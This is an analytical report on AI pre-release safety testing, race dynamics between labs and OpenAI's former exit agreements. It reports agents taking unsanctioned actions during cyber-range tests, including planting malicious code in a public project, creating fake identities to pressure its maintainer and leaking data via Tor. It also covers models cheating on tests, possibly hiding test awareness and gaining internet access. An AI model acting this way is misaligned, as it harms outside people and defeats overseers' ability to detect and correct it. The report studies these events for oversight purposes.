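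In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which an agent must solve a challenge such as finding protected data. To measure the models' full ability, the testers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

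Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would miss the behaviour 43% of the time. A tester would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the runs do not fit the formula's assumptions well. The pooled rate averages over large differences between models. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. At those rates, ten runs would miss the behaviour about 10% of the time with Mythos 5 and about 75% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is based on only one run that went wrong, so it could easily be far off.

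The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. A single unusual run may have caused several others, so the 122 runs may contain less information than 122 separate trials would. The task also varied by accident. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

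The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. The unsanctioned behaviour at AISI began on 25 July, but staff discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They then searched the transcripts of all the runs. If testers noticed only half of the failures in the earlier example, 3,000 runs would give them a 78% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%.

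AISI has since promised to limit internet access more tightly and to add monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company also withheld its newest model from AISI, leaving the institute no time to test it before release.

### Can automation make up for lost days?

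In the formula, the chance of seeing a failure depends on the number of runs, however many days they take. A team that can do 600 runs a day instead of 60 completes 3,000 in five days and has the same 95% chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 failure. This is the best argument for OpenAI's defense of the o3 schedule, which cited automation, The Decoder reported.

Automation also saves time by letting developers reuse a test on every new model and run many copies at once while their staff do something else. A monitor can sort the transcripts so that people read only the suspicious ones, as METR did when it read 27 runs instead of 385. A week of testing in 2026 can therefore include far more work than a week in 2023. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said its "most extensive evaluation period yet" had combined large-scale automated testing with human red teaming, in which people deliberately attack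 a model's safeguards.

This reasoning works well for failures that testers already know about and can score automatically, but less well when the tests have become too easy. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling on most of the company's tests of autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. It needed harder tests rather than more runs of the same ones. Harder tests take time to build, but a developer can build them long before the model is ready.

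Automation also tends to miss what nobody thought to look for. AISI's automated scoring could record whether an agent solved the challenge, but the institute had no monitor for fake identities or messages to strangers. Once people knew what had happened, automated searches helped them find other cases.

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another, or to judge itself. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that most of the results in that model's system card come from Claude evaluating Claude. A model may overlook the same problems in its own behaviour that its developers overlooked in training it. Monitors also catch some behaviours more reliably than others. The one METR used caught 95% of known cheating by other models, but only 79% of artificial examples in which a model reasoned about deliberately underperforming. Human readers remain a useful check, but a short deadline cuts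 into their work more than any other part of the process.

### Earlier tests and smaller updates

Developers can also save time at the end by testing earlier. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 during training, including some without safety training, as well as the final candidate. Some checkpoints did better on tests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and others on cyberattacks or autonomy. Anthropic used the highest score any of them reached, which reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability because one checkpoint performed poorly. A developer that does this may have months of results before the final version exists. Outside testers mostly start near the end, so early testing adds much more to the company's own evidence than to theirs.

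Some releases need less testing because they change little. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, whose time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. For such a small update, testers can concentrate on confirming that nothing important has changed. But METR's conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's assurances, for example that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these statements.

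A short assessment that relies on an earlier one also inherits its mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares that model with the more capable Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low "alignment risk", the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Four days later AISI discovered what Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, had done in its tests. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, and attributed the change to uncertainty created by recent incidents in cyber evaluations. The incidents weakened the comparison that Anthropic had used to vouch for Opus 5, though they do not prove that the model was unsafe.

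### When the model recognises the test

More testing time helps little if a model behaves differently under test. Suppose it misbehaves once in 1,000 ordinary tasks but never when it recognises an evaluation. If it recognises every test, it will show no failures in 300 runs or in 3,000.

METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably tell fairly easily that METR's tasks were tests. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. However, METR called this evidence weak and hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main tests in future, which would be easier with more time.

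When a model doesn't mention being in a test, it is hard to know whether it has recognised the test. thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.6 could often tell an evaluation from real use even when its reasoning did not mention this. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this had not yet distorted the results much. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in Apollo Research's testing, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

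Testers can make their scenarios more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. The team also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real deployment. Convincing simulations take effort to prepare, and testers have to improve them as models get better at spotting artificial details.

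When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misbehaviour. If a later model showed less misbehaviour, METR would have to ask whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or the model had learned to avoid detection. METR said a traditional pre-release evaluation could not settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Another month of outside testing would not answer the question, though evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

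## Does competition explain the shorter tests?

Leaders of AI companies say that competition makes their industry more dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". On this view, a company that spends an extra month on testing falls a month behind any rival that doesn't, so every company tests less than it would like. But poor management, rapid growth or a sincere belief that a week is enough could also explain the short tests.

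### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this argument mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

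A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards other teams. The team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Cutting precautions slightly makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes a win more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If *n* teams compete and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each chooses

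*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete precautions if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1, two teams and maximum enmity, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk down to zero.

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its capability, and 67% if each knows only its own or if both teams' capabilities are public. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of precaution, *s*, is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes half the possible precautions, and one that is 0.1 ahead takes a tenth.

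Armstrong and colleagues describe the path to this outcome as a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others. This can happen without any team being reckless. But the model is much simpler than the AI industry. It assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI systems and several of them make money at once. Its *s* also covers every kind of precaution, not only testing time.

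### A two-company example

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows the same problem for testing alone. Two companies are about to release similar models, and each must choose between full and brief testing. The numbers combine everything a company cares about, including profit and safety.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests fully** | 5 each | Company 1, rival 7 |
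| **Company tests briefly** | Company 7, rival 1 | 3 each |

If the rival tests fully, the company gets 7 from brief testing and 5 from full testing. If the rival tests briefly, the company gets 3 from brief testing and 1 from full testing. Each company does better with brief testing whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they would get 5 each if both tested fully.

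A penalty of 3 on brief testing makes full testing the better choice. Brief testing now brings 4 against a careful rival and 0 against a hasty one, while full testing still brings 5 and 1. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if companies that test briefly were certain to receive it. If a company that tests briefly has only a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be above 4.

Customers and job applicants can also change the incentives by rewarding companies that test carefully. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says other companies then became much more interested in that practice. thezvi likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful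 AI, which pushes its rivals to go faster.

Repeated releases can also encourage full testing. Suppose each company tests fully until the other cuts a test short, and from then on both test briefly. The first company to cut a test short gains 2 points once and loses 2 points at every later release, so it has a good reason not to do it. This works only if each company can see how long the other tested, and developers often do not publish that. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, OpenAI has complained of a similar problem, saying that it has to make choices about safety without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

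### What the companies' policies allow

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have safety frameworks that take their rivals' behaviour into account. Under its framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a type of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability for that type of risk and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

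OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unsafe release would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, blocking the same request in ChatGPT protects fewer people. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then remove most of its own and still meet it. In that case, only the limit on overall risk would constrain OpenAI, and OpenAI itself judges whether a change respects that limit.

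A less conspicuous passage in the framework also makes rivals relevant to ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, one factor is the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not require a public announcement when the group takes that risk into account.

Both passages concern safeguards, and neither permits OpenAI to shorten a test. The clause also came 11 months after GPT-4o's release, so it cannot explain that model's week of testing. But it does show that OpenAI had decided in advance that it could lower its standards in response to a competitor's conduct.

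Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model, in which the leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is.

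In his September essay, Amodei gave Anthropic's general reason for staying in the race, arguing that holding back from building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also called building it too fast "reckless". In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. The post called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

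### The delays of 2026

If competition always won, companies would not give up time voluntarily. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times.

| Company | What it delayed or stopped | When | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | The summer's incidents were not yet public |
| OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | July | The attack on Hugging Face |
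| OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Announced 18 August | The attack, and early test results for Astra |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Breaches of outside systems by its own models |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | A model's unauthorised internet access on 20 September |
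| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Researchers' concerns, after the earlier incidents |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to at least January | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Most of these decisions followed a public incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped some research runs immediately after the Hugging Face attack and reviewed each one before letting it resume. The stricter rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

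OpenAI's second stated reason for the August pause was early evidence that Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. When it announced that evidence earlier, OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack. A result from the company's own tests therefore contributed to the pause, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have paused on that result without the attack.

Anthropic's pause has a similar history. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company disclosed its own models' breaches after OpenAI's announcement. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

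OpenAI's September stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's own account. A research model in training had used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, whereas in July the news came from a victim.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the race argument, because OpenAI gave up a product that already had a planned release date. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. But OpenAI made the decision eight days after the September incident, when it was under intense scrutiny. GPT-6 Astra was also already available, so the company gave up an improvement but still had a current model to sell.

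These delays fit the two-company example better than they first appear to. A public incident can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and invite regulation, so it works like the penalty that makes full testing profitable. A company that pauses after an incident may still be following its commercial interests, which the incident has changed.

Competition is a harder explanation to apply to Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. If he is right, Anthropic accepted a real competitive loss before the summer's incidents became public. But it was also ahead of its rivals, which is when the race model predicts the most caution. A delay by a company that was level with its rivals would be a better test.

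### New delays since October

Anthropic's latest delay may come closer to that test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

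Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the same post gives a reason to believe the delay, which is that Anthropic had already told investors about it in a filing on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

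Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, so investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay. But the shares were also joining a major stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay.

Some competitors kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show why a company that waits might worry about falling behind, but they do not prove that Google tested any of the models badly.

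Also on 30 November, OpenAI called for common safety standards. Its *People must remain in control of the future* defends commercial competition, saying it drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. But according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared rules. Amodei similarly argued that voluntary action by single companies would not be enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

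Both companies stand to gain from blaming competition because it makes their past haste look like the market's fault. Critics cited by Asianet Newsable see another possible benefit, since tighter regulation could give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. The warning in Anthropic's filing is more persuasive than the essays because the company was telling investors about a cost to itself.

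OpenAI's proposal would measure each company's progress partly by how well its models predict text. This could also be a problem, because in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, public knowledge of capabilities surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. But they acknowledge that secrecy can keep teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. Knowing how carefully a rival tests, rather than how capable its models are, could make that agreement easier to keep.

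### Management, growth and honest disagreement

Weak management explains some of OpenAI's failures better than competition does. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's admission that it never monitored the model that escaped in July. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs in which models used tools. It misjudged where the danger lay, and pressure to meet a launch date does not readily explain that mistake, because the escaped model was for research only.

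The company's structure may have contributed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved.

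Poor management at one company cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because Anthropic has different managers and has also given outside testers a week or less. Short tests at several companies suggest a shared cause, and competition is one candidate.

Technology is another explanation for the shorter tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. More frequent improvements leave less time for each test, even for a developer with no rivals. Such a developer could still save up several improvements and test them together, but competition makes that harder.

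Fast growth is even harder to separate from competition. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown "at a blistering pace" and "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". The full article in DT Next also quotes Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron, who thought OpenAI still had the security practices of a start-up. A company can outgrow its procedures without having any rivals, but OpenAI grew so quickly partly because it was competing.

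The launch date seems to have set the length of GPT-4o's safety tests. OpenAI's preparedness team may sincerely have thought that a week was enough, but if the team had chosen a week because it was the right length, OpenAI would have had no reason to promise more time in future. Short tests of other models could reflect honest disagreement about risk rather than pressure.

Still, a launch date doesn't prove that competition caused the hurry. The New York Times article about the 2026 emails doesn't mention a rival's launch as the executives' reason for rushing. They could have been thinking of customers or investors. An internal message giving a competitor's plans as the reason for the date would be much stronger evidence.

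Sincere beliefs about risk can also drive the race. During the August pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the race model, people who hold such views have high enmity, meaning they think a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster. They may be right about the rival, but both sides will take fewer precautions the more strongly each believes this.

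## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former staff silent?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made the practice public on 17 May, days after the launch of GPT-4o. The following week Vox, the news site that ran the article, published some of the exit documents. An employee who resigned over GPT-4o's rushed safety tests would probably have received similar documents.

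### What departing employees signed

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which were stakes in the profits of a holding company called Aestas. A quarter of an employee's units normally vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Most employees assumed that vested units, like salary already paid, were theirs to keep.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave people who left 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims over anything that had happened so far. If they did not sign, they lost all their units, including vested ones, and had to return any payouts received on those units since leaving.

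That condition mentioned legal claims but not criticism, so an employee who read it on joining could reasonably have expected to give up only the right to sue. But it also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI decide what else went into the document.

The General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned required much more of them. In its first part, the employee released OpenAI from claims of every kind, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing and claims the employee did not yet know about. Someone who discovered a month later that OpenAI had punished them for a safety complaint would already have given up the right to sue, to the extent the law allows.

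The non-disparagement clause barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Because the clause covered disparaging statements as well as defamatory ones, which are false by definition, a true criticism could break it. The clause had no end date and bound only the employee, so OpenAI could still criticise them. It made exceptions for court orders and for rights that no contract can remove, such as the right under US labour law to act together with colleagues over working conditions.

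A separate paragraph required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Employees could show them to a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser or close family, but were liable if any of those people revealed the terms. According to Piper's first article, as Pixel Envy quotes it, even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. Former employees who avoided talking about OpenAI therefore could not explain why, and outsiders could mistake their silence for approval. Current staff could not learn from them what they would have to sign when they left.

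The form also restated the employee's duty of confidentiality and gave a long list of what it covered, including policies, operational procedures, staffing and practices. Those categories would cover how long a safety test lasted and how many people worked on it. Employees needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of this.

Former employees who signed to keep their equity could still lose all of it, in principle even over a single critical interview ten years later. If OpenAI proved a breach, the form entitled it to the return of the equity, damages and its legal costs. A private arbitrator, rather than a judge or jury, would decide the dispute.

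In exchange for these promises, the form let employees keep the equity they had already earned and offered nothing else. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Seven days to decide

OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the General Release expired after seven days. In practice, they had a week to find a lawyer, understand a long contract and decide whether to risk losing what could be millions of dollars.

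Vox saw emails in which OpenAI held people to the deadline. In the spring of 2024, one employee asked for another week, and a company representative answered that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". The representative added that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

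Employees nevertheless had to declare in the form that they were signing voluntarily and without duress, and that they were not relying on any statement outside the document. A manager's spoken assurance that OpenAI would never enforce the clause would therefore have given them little protection.

Vox reported that most former employees gave in. One who refused and hired a lawyer received new documents. OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units, but wrote that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

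### Why control over share sales was enough

A tender offer is an organised sale in which a private company lets people sell their shares to approved investors. OpenAI had no stock market listing, and it states on its website that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. The holding company's agreement let its manager, another OpenAI company, decide who could take part in a tender offer, how much they could sell and at what price.

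Employees could not count on income from the units while they waited. The first page of the agreement warns that the company may never make a profit and may reinvest all its cash.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that was true, the company could still prevent critics from selling any of the equity they kept.

The threat could also work without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Suppose an employee has $2 million in units and sees only a one-in-ten chance that the company will take them away. Refusing to sign then has an expected cost of $200,000, while signing costs nothing in cash. If nearly everyone signs, the company has almost no one to punish, so its record looks clean.

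OpenAI could also buy out former employees at any time, at what the agreement called fair market value. A buyout would have given them cash but ended their share in the company's growth. Fortune (2024) reported in December that OpenAI's valuation had doubled over the past year to $157 billion, so a former employee bought out a year earlier would have missed half of the units' new value.

After Vox's reports, a former employee asked OpenAI in writing whether it would exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. He told the company that he and others needed answers before they could "feel safe from retaliation", according to CNBC (2024).

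An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked. But documents seen by CNBC (2024) showed that former employees typically sold months after current staff. In at least two tender offers, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. The rules also excluded former employees who had joined a competitor.

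### Kokotajlo refused, Saunders signed

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later criticised the testing of o3, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He explained his decision on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, after the user simeon_c suggested that donors might compensate him.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was unsure how to value the equity he was giving up, but that it was probably "about 85% of my family’s net worth at least". He was giving it up so that he could still criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

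Gazetteer SF values the equity at about $1.7 million, and Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* at about $2 million. Estimates can differ because the equity had no public price, and Kokotajlo's own statement on the forum gave only the proportion. Wikipedia reports that by May 2024 he had confirmed that he still had the equity, although he had expected to lose it when he refused, and some accounts say that he did.

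Kokotajlo was still not completely free to speak. He pointed out on LessWrong that he remained under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. In June he said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that these made it "tricky" to describe what was going wrong at OpenAI, Gazetteer SF reports. But he could give critical opinions that the exit agreement would have barred. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him telling the Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there".

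William Saunders, the safety researcher who signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his shares, had left two months earlier. He announced his resignation on LessWrong, and when someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". Kokotajlo said openly that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI became more powerful.

Saunders said nothing about rushed safety work when he resigned, so the public did not learn of his concerns then. OpenAI later announced that it was releasing former staff from their promises, and by July he was criticising the company's rushed safety work on a podcast. The timing suggests that the agreement had kept him quiet, though he may have had other reasons for not discussing a recent resignation.

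### What the executives knew

Altman responded to Piper's first article the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, apologised, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for not catching it sooner.

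The documents that Vox then published make these statements harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's agreement in April 2023, which plainly set out the 60-day condition and the cancellation of units. Kwon had signed the separation letter, which stated that departing employees had to sign a release to keep their vested units. The General Release named Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as OpenAI's signatory.

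The agreement that Altman signed contained the power to cancel equity, so either he signed it without knowing this or his statement about cancelling equity was untrue. He may not have read the agreement closely, since it was long and full of tax rules. His signature also doesn't show that he knew about the lifelong ban on criticism, because the agreement required only a release of claims. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the documents contradicted him.

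Kwon's defence has a different weakness. He had signed a letter containing the threat, so he could have noticed the problem then. The team may have caught it in April, but that same spring company representatives were still telling departing employees to sign within seven days.

According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov made the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor. A named person's formal statement to a court deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation, but it remains an allegation.

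### What OpenAI changed

On 22 May 2024 OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and began contacting them to say so. Altman had at first offered only to help worried former employees who contacted him.

In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI may have excluded these provisions because each side had gained something from the bargain. But an employee usually needs some bargaining power to win such a promise, so the exception probably applied most often to senior people, who may know the most about how the company makes decisions. Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was releasing a majority of its former employees, so some may still have been bound.

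The release also left the duty of confidentiality in place, so former staff still could not reveal unpublished facts about safety tests.

OpenAI's first announcement did not cover share sales either. Vox had urged OpenAI to promise never to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. In June OpenAI changed many of its rules, according to a document that CNBC saw.

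| Issue | Earlier terms | After the changes of May and June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vested units of people who do not sign | OpenAI could cancel them after 60 days | OpenAI says it will never cancel them |
| Forced purchase at fair market value | Allowed at any time | OpenAI says it will not enforce the provision |
| Sales limit in a tender offer | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff in at least two offers | The same for both |
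| Former staff who work for a competitor | Excluded | Same treatment as other former staff |
| More sellers than buyers | Former staff typically sold months later | Current staff have priority |
| Donating equity to charity, with tax benefits | OpenAI could limit this to current staff | Not addressed |

The new rules made it much harder to single out a critic, because everyone in the same category now had the same limit. Former employees were still worse off than current ones when a sale attracted too many sellers. OpenAI also promised to rewrite the equity documents, which matters because it is easier to withdraw a promise not to use a power than to restore that power once it has been removed from a contract.

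### The open letter and the complaint

Kokotajlo and Saunders were among the current and former employees who turned from their own contracts to the industry's in June 2024. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that Joshua Achiam criticised as a breach of trust, asked developers of advanced AI to accept four principles:

- Companies would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising concerns about risk.
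- Employees would have a way to report concerns internally that was verifiably anonymous.
- Companies would support a culture in which staff could criticise them about risks, including to regulators and the public.
- Companies would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already partly met the first principle when the letter appeared. The fourth asked for much more, since it would let employees break confidentiality in some cases. It would have helped someone in Kokotajlo's position, but the hardest practical question is who decides that the other processes have failed. An employee may think managers ignored a warning when those managers considered it and disagreed.

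In July the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The Washington Post (2024) obtained a letter in which whistleblowers told the SEC's leadership about a formal complaint against OpenAI. They alleged that the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter, dated 1 July, was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage such reports.

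*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm KKC, calls the contracts illegal. The General Release that Vox published is more mixed, because it stated that employees could file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. An employee who read the whole form would have known they could report to the SEC.

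But the same form made employees give up any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. This could weaken the incentive to report, although the wording leaves unclear whether it covered a reward from the SEC itself. The complaint also concerned other contracts, so the permission in the exit form does not address all of it.

Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) wrote that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". He based this concern on a copy of the whistleblowers' letter, so his intervention added political pressure but no new evidence.

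### Former staff and their equity since 2024

The next large share sale after OpenAI changed its rules was to the Japanese investor SoftBank. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees became eligible to sell shares at $210 each, according to Fortune. SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, an average of up to $4 million per person. Including former employees was consistent with the promises OpenAI had made in June, but these figures do not show whether the company left out anyone who had criticised it.

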